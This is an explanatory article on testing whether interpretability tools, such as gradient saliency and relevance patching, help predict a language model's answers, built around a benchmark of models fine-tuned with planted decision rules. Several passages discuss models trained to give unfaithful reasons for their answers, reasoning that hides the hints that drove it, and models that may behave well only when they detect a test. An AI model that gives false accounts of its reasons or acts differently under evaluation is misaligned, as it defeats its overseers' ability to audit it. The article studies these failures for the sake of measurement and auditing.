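# Which interpretability methods predict a language model's behaviour better than simple baselines

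## What predicting a model's behaviour means

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. The people who build one can look up every number inside it and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's outputs from those numbers, and it has produced many methods. These methods are hard to judge because, for most behaviour, nobody knows the true explanation to compare a proposed one against. Prediction provides another way to test them. If a method has found something real about how a model works, a person who learns what it found should become better at predicting what the model will do.

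In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to follow hidden rules. A third of these models answer yes or no when a user describes a car and asks whether to buy it. Each car has ten attributes. Brand (Toyota or BMW), colour, drivetrain, interior and condition take two values each, while year, horsepower, fuel economy, number of seats and price are numbers. Each rule uses between one and four of the ten. Someone who sees a model's answers for ten cars has to guess its answers for ninety more, and the question is whether looking inside the model helps.

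How much a hint from inside the model helps depends on how much can be inferred from the ten answers alone. If the rule uses one attribute, the answers are usually enough to identify it, because an irrelevant two-valued attribute lines up perfectly with ten yes-or-no answers only about once in five hundred times. A rule with three attributes is harder to infer. For example, a leather interior might count only for used cars below a certain price, and ten random cars will include one or two of that sort. In that case, a hint from inside the model could help a lot.

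The target model is the model under study, and the predictor is the person or program that predicts its behaviour. In recent work, the predictor is usually another language model.

### Inside the model

Zhong and colleagues' car models all started as the smallest version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed list. Gemma 2's list has 256,128 entries (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024, *Gemma 2*). The model receives numbers digit by digit, so a price of $50,000 takes up several tokens. It looks up each token in a table to get the token's embedding, a vector of 2,304 numbers.

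These vectors then pass through 26 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on every token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update, with some technical steps left out, as a plain sum:

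new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, which makes it a natural place to apply interpretability methods. The numbers in it are activations, which the model computes afresh for each input, unlike its weights, which it learned in training and which stay the same for every input.

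After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by the unembedding matrix, which in Gemma 2 is the embedding table used a second time. This gives a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. For the car model, only the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits matters. If D is the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit, the odds of "yes" against "no" are e to the power D. A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 3 means odds of about twenty to one.

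A gradient measures how fast such a score changes when a number in the network changes slightly. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the approximation that most gradient methods rely on. When a vector inside the model changes slightly, the change in the score is roughly the gradient multiplied by the vector's change, entry by entry, and added up. One backward pass through the network yields the gradient of D for every token's embedding. A large gradient at "BMW" suggests that the brand matters for this car, but doesn't establish it, because the approximation holds for small changes and swapping BMW for Toyota is not a small change.

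Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model's weights by training it further on a narrower set of examples. Zhong and colleagues used it to teach Gemma 2 the car rules, so the rules are in the weights and not in the prompt.

What a predictor can learn about a model depends on access. With black-box access, a person can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also counts the freedom to fine-tune as part of white-box access, and describes a grey zone between the two, where a user might see the output probabilities but little more. It argues that serious audits need white-box access. That may well be right for audits as a whole, which include attacks on the model and attempts to retrain it. But access to a model's internal numbers doesn't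 by itself give a person knowledge of the model. For a car description of some sixty tokens, the residual stream alone comes to about 3.6 million numbers. An interpretability method has to reduce these to a short report, such as a score for each attribute or a list of labelled concepts. A prediction test evaluates this report, which is called the readout.

Asking the model for its reasons would be much easier but is unreliable, because the account it gives may be missing or false. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. Across 12 reasoning models, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases, depending on the model.

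### The test as a subtraction

The measure of a readout's worth is its uplift:

uplift = score with the readout − score without it, on the same items

Without the second term, the score without readouts, a method can look predictive when it adds nothing. One method that Zhong and colleagues tried is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model to see which words score highest at that point. On rules with a single attribute, a predictor given ten known answers and logit-lens readouts got 94.6% of the unseen answers right. The same predictor got 94.4% with the ten answers alone. The uplift is 0.2 percentage points, and the 90% confidence interval on each score is nearly 3 points either way, so the readouts added no detectable accuracy.

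High accuracy alone doesn't show whether the tool helped, because it may reflect an easy rule, a capable predictor or a large number of examples. Subtracting the score without the readout removes these effects, provided they are the same with and without it. The items therefore have to match. If one method was tested on more single-attribute rules than another, the comparison would mostly measure the rules. For this reason, Zhong and colleagues gave every method the same ten cars for each model, and gave all the language-model predictors the same instructions.

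Uplift can also be negative, because real predictors, unlike an ideal one, fail to ignore useless readouts. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured the uplift from explanations that models write for their own answers and found that it was positive on average. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five of the study's predictors got the model's next answer wrong.

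Mayne and colleagues also propose a correction for high baselines. A predictor that already scores 94% has only 6 points left to gain, so they divide the uplift by the room that remains:

normalised gain = (score with − score without) / (1 − score without)

By this measure, a rise from 94% to 96% closes a third of the gap, and a rise from 60% to 62% closes a twentieth. The correction is fair, but it becomes unreliable as the baseline approaches 100%, as Mayne and colleagues warn. With the logit-lens figures above, the normalised gain is under 4%. If the baseline had been one point lower, which is well within the noise, the gain would have been 18%. For results near 100%, it is safer to look at the plain difference and its error bars.

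### Four things to predict

So far, "behaviour" has meant the model's answer to a new input. Researchers also use the term for at least three other things, each of which needs its own baseline.

Predicting a model's behaviour can mean predicting its answer to a new input. Held-out accuracy measures the share of the target model's outputs that the predictor gets right on inputs it has not seen answered. According to *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), interpretability researchers rarely test their claims about how a model works in this way. The paper sets a harder version of the task, in which the unseen inputs differ in kind from the familiar ones. Several rules may fit a model's answers equally well on familiar data and give different answers only on the unfamiliar data. The aim is to predict which rule the model will follow there, using only its internals on familiar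 data.

Predicting the effect of an edit means taking a prompt whose answer is known and predicting how the answer would change if the prompt were edited. For example, if a model said yes to a car, would it still say yes if the price were $60,000? *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a large test of this type, built from ordinary user conversations. In one conversation, Gemma 3 had to explain a script and said that the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9. The true range is 2 to 11. The mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30.

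Karvonen and colleagues used many such experiments to write counterfactual claims, each stating that a given edit would change how often the model shows a given behaviour. They labelled a claim true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it had changed it by 15 points or less. The predictor reads the conversation and the claim, then gives a probability that the claim is true. The baseline predictor is given only the conversation. The highest achievable score is unknown, because the effects of some edits may be impossible to foresee without trying them. The difference between the tool's score and the baseline's is still informative, because the same limit applies to both.

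An edited prompt is also a new input, and some tests fall between editing a prompt and choosing a new one. For example, Mayne and colleagues show the predictor one case, such as a patient's record, along with the model's answer. They then ask it to predict the model's answer for another real record that differs in at most two features.

Unlike the other tests, predicting whether the model will err requires a right answer that exists independently of the model. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks where the answer is easy to check, such as whether an item's price falls between two bounds. Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign leaves the arithmetic the same, but the model gets more of the questions wrong, and the predictor has to identify which ones. The natural baseline is the model's own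 confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to the answer it gave. This baseline is harder to beat than a handful of solved examples, and it needs a little more than black-box access. A method that scores well on this task may still fail on the car problem, because on an open-ended question it can predict that the model will go wrong without predicting what the model will output.

Predicting how often an output occurs means estimating its probability over a whole distribution of inputs, rather than predicting what the model does on a single input. The baseline to beat is plain sampling, which runs the model on many inputs and counts how often the output appears. A few thousand inputs are enough for a common output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study outputs with probabilities between one in a hundred thousand and one in a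 billion, and allow each method 65,536 runs of the model. An output at the rare end of that range would appear about 0.00007 times on average in that many runs, so the count will almost certainly be zero, as it would be for an output a thousand times rarer. To get the true values for comparison, Wu and Hilton ran each model on more than four billion inputs. Rare outputs matter because, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, they become certain to occur eventually when a model is used heavily. For example, a fault with a chance of one in a hundred million will occur about ten times in a billion queries.

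Anyone with black-box access can check some of these forecasts, such as the model's answers on ninety cars or the effect of renaming two variables, by simply running the model. Karvonen and colleagues concede this about their own test but defend it as a stand-in for cases that no experiment can settle. People most want interpretability in those cases, for instance when they suspect that a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested. If a tool fails when its answers can be checked, there is little reason to trust it when they can't. Forecasts of errors and rare outputs are useful even to someone who can run the model, because users often don't know the right answer and can't feasibly sample a billion inputs for every fault they worry about.

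A readout can pass one of these tests and fail another. In an early example, *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) measured whether explanations make a model "simulatable", meaning that people can predict its outputs. One method, which justified each output by pointing to a similar known case, raised people's accuracy by 9.5 percentage points on edited inputs and lowered it by 2.6 points on new inputs. The drop is small enough to be chance, and the gain is only slightly larger than chance would explain, so the safe reading is that the method showed some benefit on edited inputs and none on new ones.

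Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read activations. Tools of the same kinds had already helped auditors uncover behaviour that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model, but these three did not improve predictions of how prompt edits would change a model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a trained-in quirk is easier to notice because it tends to show up in the activations as a concept that the prompt never mentions. When an ordinary feature of the prompt causes a behaviour, the readout lists that feature along with everything else in the text, and the predictor still has to work out whether it made any difference.

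## Planting a known rule and setting the baseline

A prediction test requires a behaviour whose cause the tester knows and a fair baseline score from a predictor that doesn't use a readout. Zhong and colleagues know the cause because they train a decision rule into the model themselves. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted behaviour a model organism.

### From a decision tree to a trained model

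Each planted rule is a decision tree, a series of questions about an input's fields (named attributes, such as a car's price or colour) in which each answer determines the next question. To make a tree of depth 3, Zhong and colleagues pick three of the ten fields at random and build the tree so that every path from top to bottom includes a question about each, though not always in the same order. Questions about numeric fields split inputs at a threshold near the middle of the field's range, and questions about two-valued fields split them by value. Every path ends in a "yes" or a "no", chosen at random but with the constraint that the tree gives each answer to at least 40% of inputs. A tree of depth d has 2^d − 1 questions and 2^d endings, so at depth 4 there are 15 questions and 16 endings.

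Buying a car is one of three scenarios. In the second, the model recommends whether to watch a film. In the third, it decides whether a request to an AI system violates policy, given facts such as how closely people are overseeing the system. Each scenario has five two-valued fields and five numeric ones. Zhong and colleagues illustrate the policy scenario with this request and a rule of depth 3:

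| Field | Value | In the planted rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment phase | Deployment | no |
| Conversation turns | 12 | no |
| Minutes since last request | 5 | no |
| User authorisation | Unauthorised | no |
| User trust score | 22 out of 100 | no |
| Request complexity | 85 out of 100 | no |
| Risk estimate | 90 out of 100 | yes |
| Tool access | Enabled | no |
| Oversight level | Low | yes |
| Logging | Off | yes |

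The tree first checks oversight, which is low, then logging, which is off, and then whether the risk estimate exceeds 70, which it does, so the answer is "yes". The other seven fields don't affect the answer, even though an unauthorised user with a low trust score looks like an obvious reason to suspect a violation. Common sense about policy violations therefore can't replace finding the rule.

Zhong and colleagues put a tree into a model by fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B on 100,000 examples labelled with the tree's answers. The examples use about a thousand sentence templates, and the later test uses a format that appears in none of them, so a model can't pass by memorising a sentence pattern. The researchers keep a model only if it gives the tree's answer on more than 95% of 2,000 new inputs. About nine in ten pass, and the researchers retrain the others from a new random start. The final collection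 has 720 models, twenty for each combination of four tree depths, three scenarios and three training setups.

Training the rule into the model takes much more compute than writing it into the prompt, but it tests whether a tool can find a policy that the model has learned. If the rule were in the prompt, a tool could succeed by repeating it. A model that passes the 95% filter can still break its rule occasionally, so the prediction test uses only inputs on which the model and the tree agree.

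How a rule is planted can affect the results. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models to show harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines in any military context. They used seven training methods, tuned so that each habit appeared about equally often under all of them. White-box tools still found a habit much more easily in some models than in others. The 720 Pando models were all trained with one method. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the car models and found that their score on a test of general conversation had fallen to 85.7% of the original Gemma's.

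Zhong and colleagues argue that failures in such a simple setting are informative, since a tool that can't find a three-field rule is unlikely to work in a real audit. The blog post *Pando a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods*, a personal account by one of the benchmark's makers, also treats the negative results as more trustworthy than the positive ones, because each field in these rules matches particular words in the prompt, which helps methods that score words. This is a good reason to discount the successes, but the failures need some discounting too, because a tool might miss a rule that narrow training left in an unusual form. Karvonen and colleagues consider it unclear whether uplift on planted behaviours carries over to unplanted ones.

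### Three ways to explain an answer

Suppose a readout leads a predictor to oversight, logging and risk. That is only impressive if there was no easier way to learn the same thing, and the easiest way is to ask the model. *Pando a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods* reports that many model organisms reveal their secret when asked directly. Zhong and colleagues use the term "elicitation confounder" for the error of crediting a white-box tool with information that prompting would also have produced.

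One defence is to check for leaks and exclude the models that have them. Szablewski and colleagues showed samples of each model's ordinary output to a language model that had not been told the planted habit, and asked it to guess the habit. Samples from most models revealed almost nothing. Samples from some of the submarine models revealed more, so the researchers excluded those models from the main comparison.

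Zhong and colleagues instead control what a model will say about itself, through three training setups:

- **Faithful explanations.** The model learns to follow its answer with a short, true reason. For the request above it would say "yes", because oversight is low, logging is off and the risk estimate is above 70.
- **No explanation.** The model learns from inputs and bare answers.
- **Unfaithful explanations.** The researchers draw a second tree of the same depth from entirely different fields. The model learns to give the first tree's answer with the second tree's reasons. For the request above, it would cite the unauthorised user, a complexity above 80 and a trust score below 50. All three statements are true of the request, and none of them affects the answer.

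To get an elicited explanation, the tester writes the start of the model's reply, consisting of its answer and the word "because", and lets the model continue for ten tokens. The predictor receives these continuations along with the ten known answers. Averaged over the three scenarios, it then predicts this share of unseen answers correctly:

| Training setup | Ten answers only | With elicited explanation | Uplift in points |
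|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 73.0% | 81.8% | +8.8 |
| No explanation | 75.0% | 76.4% | +1.4 |
| Unfaithful | 75.0% | 73.1% | −1.9 |

Each accuracy has a 90% confidence interval of about two points either way. The faithful models serve as a check on the test. An uplift of 8.8 points means that ten answers leave much to learn and that the predictor can use extra information. Without this result, a white-box method might have failed to help only because the predictor was too weak to benefit from anything.

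The predictor did 1.9 points worse with the unfaithful models' explanations than without them. That difference is small enough to be noise, but the predictor's written rules show that the false reasons did influence it. It wrongly named fields from the false rule 21.8% of the time, while Zhong and colleagues would expect 15.2% if its mistakes were spread evenly across all irrelevant fields.

*Pando a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods* reports that asking the models with no explanation training for a reason sometimes brings out relevant information. But one model, whose rule was to accept used cars only, produced no text after "yes, because". Wang and colleagues point out that the released models had learned to output only a single word, so an empty reply may reflect lost fluency more than a rule that the model can't put into words. This weakens the comparison with a deployed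 model that talks fluently but leaves out its real reasons. The unfaithful setup is a better analogue for that case. The stricter baseline for the models with no explanation training is 76.4%, because anyone with black-box access could reach it.

### From ten answers to a score

For each model, Zhong and colleagues prepare 100 inputs, half with the answer "yes" and half with "no". They show the predictor about ten, picked at random, and keep the rest for scoring. Every method gets the same ten, which is stricter than some earlier comparisons, where the black-box method could query the model many times but the sparse-autoencoder method had only fifty fixed prompts.

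The predictor consists of two language models. GPT-5.1 reads the ten inputs and their answers, plus the readout if there is one, and writes a rule. Its prompt includes instructions to keep the rule concise, give specific thresholds and use Occam's razor. GPT-4.1 then gets the written rule and one new input at a time, and answers yes or no. It isn't given the ten examples or the readout, so a readout can improve the score only by improving the rule.

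One car model had learned to accept only cars below a certain fuel economy. Of the ten cars shown to the predictor, GPT-5.1, the car model rejected six that got 35 miles per gallon or more and accepted four that got 30 or less. These examples place the threshold between 30 and 35, and no further reasoning can narrow that range. GPT-5.1 chose 32 and got 97% of the unseen cars right. The figure of 32 was already in the prompt, in a list of simple rules that a program had fitted to the ten cars. In this run GPT-5.1 also had attribution scores, which measure how much each field contributed to an answer. They ranked fuel economy first but couldn't locate the threshold.

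Accuracy depends on both naming the right fields and finding their thresholds, so Zhong and colleagues also score separately which fields the written rule mentions. A field can appear in the tree without affecting the answer, because the endings are random and both branches below a question may end in "no". To determine whether a field matters, they hold the other nine fixed, redraw its value 10,000 times, and count it as relevant if the answer changes more than 1% of the time.

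Idle questions are common. Wang and colleagues looked for the best single-field rule for each of the 80 car models. That rule reproduced every answer on the 100 test cars for ten of the twenty rules of depth 2, two of the twenty of depth 3, and none of depth 4. One tree of depth 3 depended only on whether the car was used, and all nine predictors that Wang and colleagues ran on it scored 100%. So depth is only a rough guide to difficulty, and an average over depth 2 combines some very easy rules with some hard ones.

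With the relevant fields settled, the score for a written rule is its field F1, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the fields it names that are relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant fields that it names:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For one car model, the relevant fields were colour, horsepower and drivetrain. GPT-5.1 wrote that the answer is "yes" for white cars with front-wheel drive and "no" otherwise. Both fields it named are relevant (precision 1), but it missed horsepower (recall 2/3), so F1 is 0.8. Its rule was 75% accurate on unseen cars, but we couldn't tell from that figure alone whether GPT-5.1 had missed a field or misplaced a threshold.

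Field F1 can detect a readout that identifies the right fields but not how to use them. Without any readout, and with models that had no explanation training, the predictor's average F1 is 61.6%. It falls from 92.5% at depth 1 to 34.0% at depth 4, where the written rules mention just over a quarter of the relevant fields. F1 can't replace accuracy, because a rule that names the right fields but reverses every direction would still have a perfect F1.

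### Baselines from guessing to tree search

The accuracy of a predictor with no readout depends on how well it uses the ten answers, so Zhong and colleagues test several such predictors. The table gives the percentage of unseen answers that each predicted correctly for models with no explanation training. The first two rows cover only the car and film scenarios, and the others cover all three.

| Predictor | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Average |
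|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority class | 48.4 | 48.6 | 48.2 | 48.4 | 48.4 |
| Logistic regression | 78.3 | 63.1 | 57.5 | 55.1 | 63.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 72.8 | 67.4 | 61.1 | 59.0 | 65.1 |
| Sample-only language model | 94.4 | 83.9 | 64.5 | 57.2 | 75.0 |
| Vote over decision trees | 97.3 | 86.6 | 66.2 | 58.2 | 77.1 |

The majority-class predictor always gives the more common answer among the ten. It scores slightly below 50% because the full set of 100 is exactly balanced. If six of the ten are "yes", only 44 of the remaining 90 are, so always answering "yes" is right 48.9% of the time.

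Logistic regression adds up a weighted contribution from each field, which suits a rule like "cheaper is better" but not one in which the interior matters only for used cars. The nearest-neighbour predictor finds the most similar of the ten inputs and copies its answer. It doesn't learn which fields matter, so it treats two cars with the same colour, seats and year as similar even when the rule depends only on price.

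Zhong and colleagues measure their tools against a sample-only baseline, which is the language model given only the ten answers. Its score varies little by subject, at 74.4% for cars, 73.6% for films and 76.8% for policy violations, but depends heavily on the rule's depth. On rules of depth 4, it does no better than copying the nearest neighbour.

On the car models of depth 3, the sample-only predictor scored 65.6%. Wang and colleagues found that the best single-field rule for the same models would have been right on 80.3% of the test cars. They identified this rule using all 100 answers, which no predictor has, but the gap of nearly 15 points shows how much a readout could gain by pointing to one good field and a sensible threshold, without revealing the rest of the tree.

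The tree vote uses no language model. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, 50,000 at each depth from 1 to 4, and discards every tree that gets any of the ten answers wrong. The remaining trees vote on each new input. If fewer than five remain, the method predicts the majority class. It has one large advantage over GPT-5.1 because it assumes that the rule is a decision tree over the ten fields, while GPT-5.1 must also allow for other kinds of rule.

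The tree vote beats the language model at every depth. Its average lead of 2.1 points could be chance on its own, but the vote also leads by 3.3 points on the models with faithful explanations and by 3.5 on those with unfaithful ones. These three results come from different models, and an average lead of 3 points over all 720 is unlikely to be chance. The vote probably does better partly because it uses every tree that fits the ten answers, while GPT-5.1 must choose one rule. Averaging is safer than choosing when the answers leave many rules possible.

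Scoring a predictor on inputs whose answers it has already seen can distort a baseline. Zhong and colleagues report 75.0% for the sample-only predictor in their paper but 77.5% on their project website. Counting the ten visible answers as correct predictions would give the higher figure, since 0.9 × 75.0 + 10 = 77.5. Counting them also shrinks every uplift by a tenth.

The other is randomness in the rule writer. Wang and colleagues ran one predictor five times on the same car model of depth 3, with the same ten cars and the same readout. It wrote a different rule nearly every time, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. On a model of depth 1, all five runs scored 100%. Averaging over 240 models, as Zhong and colleagues do for each setup, evens out most of this variation. Someone with only a few models needs repeated runs. Wang and colleagues use five and drop the best and worst before averaging.

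### How much a readout could add

There is a mathematical limit on how much any readout can improve on black-box information. Call the ten inputs and answers D, the elicited explanation V, the readout W, a new input X, and the model's answer to it Y. Let Acc* be the accuracy of an ideal predictor, one that makes the best possible use of whatever it has. Zhong and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ Acc*(D,V,W) − Acc*(D,V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y;W | D,V,X) )

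The conditional mutual information I(Y;W | D,V,X) measures how much the readout reduces uncertainty about the answer, on average, for someone who already has the ten examples, the explanation and the new input. It is measured in nats. When yes and no seem equally likely, the uncertainty about the answer is about 0.693 nats.

The left-hand inequality holds because an ideal predictor can ignore a useless readout. For the right-hand inequality, let p be the probability of "yes" given D, V and X, and let q be the probability given the readout as well. An ideal predictor chooses the likelier answer, so it is right with probability ½ + |p − ½| without the readout and ½ + |q − ½| with it. The gain is at most |q − p|, the distance the readout moves the probability. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one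 probability distribution is from another. The bound also holds when averaged over all cases, because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average, and the average divergence is the conditional mutual information.

The bound also gives the minimum information needed for a given gain in accuracy. To raise an ideal predictor's accuracy by five percentage points, a readout must carry at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats about each answer. That is less than 1% of the most information a yes-or-no answer can contain. Moving a predictor from 50/50 to 55/45 odds takes about this much information, so the bound is nearly exact in that case.

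In other cases the bound is very loose. Suppose a predictor is 90% sure of "yes" in a set of cases, and the readout splits them into two equal groups. "Yes" has a probability of 80% in one group and is certain in the other. The readout carries about 0.075 nats of information about the answer, so the bound allows a gain of up to 19 points. The true gain is zero, because "yes" is still the best guess in both groups. An ideal predictor can improve only if the readout carries information about the answer, but such information doesn't guarantee any improvement.

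The bound is most useful when it is zero. If the elicited explanation already states the full rule, the readout adds no information about the answer, and no tool can help an ideal predictor. This is the elicitation confounder in mathematical form. A strict test would therefore compare the explanation and readout together against the explanation alone. Zhong and colleagues instead give their white-box predictors the ten answers and a readout, but no elicited explanation. For models with faithful explanations, a tool could therefore score well above the sample-only 73.0% and still fall short of the 81.8% achieved by asking the model for an explanation.

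A more serious problem is that a readout can improve a real predictor, such as GPT-5.1, without adding information beyond the examples and the explanation. Zhong and colleagues write that any improvement must come from such added information, which holds for an ideal predictor but not for GPT-5.1. Suppose fuel economy is the only field that separates the accepted cars from the rejected ones in a set of ten. An ideal predictor that knew the rule used one field would already have identified fuel economy, so a readout naming it would add nothing. A real predictor might have settled on the year, which fits eight of the ten cars. The same readout would correct it and raise its accuracy, even though the conditional mutual information is zero.

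The tree vote predicts better than the language model from the same ten answers, with no access to the internals of the model being predicted, so the language model must be leaving some of the information in those answers unused. The source of an improvement doesn't matter to someone who only wants better predictions, but a claim that a tool has found something inside the model that the examples don't show should also be tested against the tree vote. On models with no explanation training, the best white-box method scored 4.7 points above the sample-only language model but only 2.6 above the tree vote, so better reasoning about the ten visible inputs could account for almost half of its apparent gain.

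## Scoring input features with gradients and relevance propagation

Relevance patching (RelP) is the white-box method that scored 4.7 points above the sample-only language model. It modifies gradient saliency, a simpler attribution method that scores each field of an input by how strongly the model's answer responds to small changes in that field's tokens.

To compute gradient saliency, Zhong and colleagues run the model on an input, such as a car description, and subtract the "no" logit from the "yes" logit to get the logit difference, Δ. A backward pass then gives the derivative of Δ with respect to each token's embedding, which is a vector with as many entries as the embedding itself. The token's score is the length of this vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

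score of token t = ‖ ∂Δ / ∂(embedding of t) ‖

A field's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. The predictor receives these scores for each of the ten cars, their averages over the ten cars, and a note that higher-scoring fields are more likely to be part of the rule.

The length of the gradient is the fastest rate at which Δ can change as the embedding moves. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the gradient at "BMW" were (0.6, −0.8), which has length 1. Moving the embedding by 0.01 in that direction would raise Δ by about 0.01. But if the step from BMW's embedding to Toyota's were (0.8, 0.6), the estimated change in Δ would be 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. So a high score means that Δ is sensitive to some small change in the token's embedding, but the one change a buyer could make, from BMW to Toyota, might have little effect. The score is also never negative, so it doesn't show whether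 a field pushed the answer towards "yes" or "no".

Zhong and colleagues report the RelP scores for a used BMW priced at $37,259, given to a model that accepts only used cars. Condition, the only field that matters, scores 7.85. Price scores 6.82, year 4.80, and colour 0.91, the lowest. Price probably scores high partly because each field's score is the sum of its token scores, and the five digits of the price take up at least five tokens, which average at most 1.4 each.

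### Why the score uses a difference of logits

It would be simpler to take the gradient of the "yes" logit alone, but that gradient can reflect things that have no effect on the answer. The model turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax formula:

probability of "yes" = e^(logit of "yes") / sum of e^(logit) over all tokens

Adding the same quantity g(x) to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by e^g(x), which cancels. The probabilities stay the same for every input, but the gradient of the "yes" logit now includes the gradient of g. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that g can be any function, so the gradients of single logits can take on any pattern without affecting the training loss.

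For example, a model's answer might depend only on price, but the model might also add 10 to all its logits whenever the car is white. The gradient of the "yes" logit would then be large at "white", even though colour never changes the answer. Subtracting the "no" logit from the "yes" logit removes the problem because the added 10 cancels: (yes + 10) − (no + 10) = yes − no. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, an image classifier. A small alteration to the network changed the heatmaps computed from its logits, but not its final outputs or the heatmaps computed from those outputs.

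Using the gradient of the probability would also remove g, but this gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. If "yes" and "no" share nearly all the probability, and p is the probability of "yes", the gradient of p equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of Δ. That factor is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.00005 when Δ is 10, so an average over ten cars would mostly reflect the few on which the model was unsure.

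### How RelP changes the backward pass

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) developed the method to estimate the results of activation patching with less compute. Activation patching runs a model on two prompts, then reruns it on the first prompt with one internal activation replaced by its value from the second. The change in the output is the causal effect of that activation. Each activation needs its own run, so patching the residual stream at every token and layer takes 1,560 runs for a 60-token prompt in a 26-layer model.

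An earlier shortcut, attribution patching, estimates all these effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass. RelP costs the same and uses the same formula, but replaces the gradient with a modified one:

RelP score = (activation on second prompt − activation on first prompt) · modified gradient

The modifications come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of attribution methods designed so that the scores in each layer add up to the same total. Each type of computation has its own backward rule:

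| Part of the model | Forward computation | Backward rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Divide a vector by a measure of its size | Hold the size constant |
| Activation function | x × Φ(x), where Φ is a smooth switch from 0 to 1 | Hold Φ(x) constant |
| Product of two signals | x × g(x) | Halve the derivative |
| Attention | Add up tokens' vectors, weighted by attention | Hold the attention weights constant |
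| Linear layer | Weighted sum | Use the ordinary derivative |

When a layer normalises its inputs, multiplying each input by its gradient can give scores that don't add up to the output. For example, dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives a first output of 0.6. Changing either input also changes the length, so the derivatives of the first output are 4²/5³ = 0.128 for the first input and −(3 × 4)/5³ = −0.096 for the second. The scores are therefore 3 × 0.128 = 0.384 and 4 × (−0.096) = −0.384, which add up to zero although the output is 0.6.

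The scores sum to zero whatever the inputs are. Gradient times input, summed over the inputs, measures how the output changes when all the inputs grow in proportion, and normalisation cancels that growth. For example, (6, 8) gives 0.6, just as (3, 4) does. If the length is treated as a constant 5, the derivatives for (3, 4) are 0.2 and 0. The scores are then 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output.

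The rule leaves out the second input's effect on the first output. If we replace the 4 with 0, the first output rises from 0.6 to 1. The ordinary gradient predicts a rise of 0.384, which is nearly right, but RelP predicts no change. RelP does better when we replace the 3 with 0. The first output then falls by 0.6, which RelP predicts exactly, while the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.384. Holding the length constant is safest when a replacement hardly changes it, which is more likely for a vector of thousands of numbers than for a vector of two.

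The rules for products and activation functions also correct scores that don't add up to the output. When a model multiplies 3 by 4 to get 12, gradient times input credits 12 to each factor, for a total of 24. Halving the derivatives brings the total back to 12. GELU, a common activation function, computes xΦ(x). At x = −0.75, its output is −0.17 but its slope is almost zero, so an ordinary gradient passes almost nothing back. Treating Φ(x) as a constant, 0.227, gives the input a score of −0.75 × 0.227 = −0.17, the full output.

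RelP's scores depend on how a network is built as well as on what it computes, because the rules apply to each layer separately. Suppose one network passes a signal through unchanged and another multiplies it by a gate that always equals 1. Their outputs are identical, but the product rule halves the score in the second network. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* describes implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks with the same outputs on all inputs get the same attributions. Unlike ordinary gradients of Δ, RelP violates this requirement. The violation may matter little for ranking fields within one model, since the same gates often process several fields.

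### Checking RelP against activation patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on sentences such as "Then, Ben and Anna went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Anna". They made 100 pairs of prompts, swapping the two names in the second prompt of each pair, and measured the difference between the two names' logits. They then calculated the correlation between each shortcut's estimates and the true effects from activation patching, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each cell below gives the correlation for attribution patching, then for RelP.

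| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
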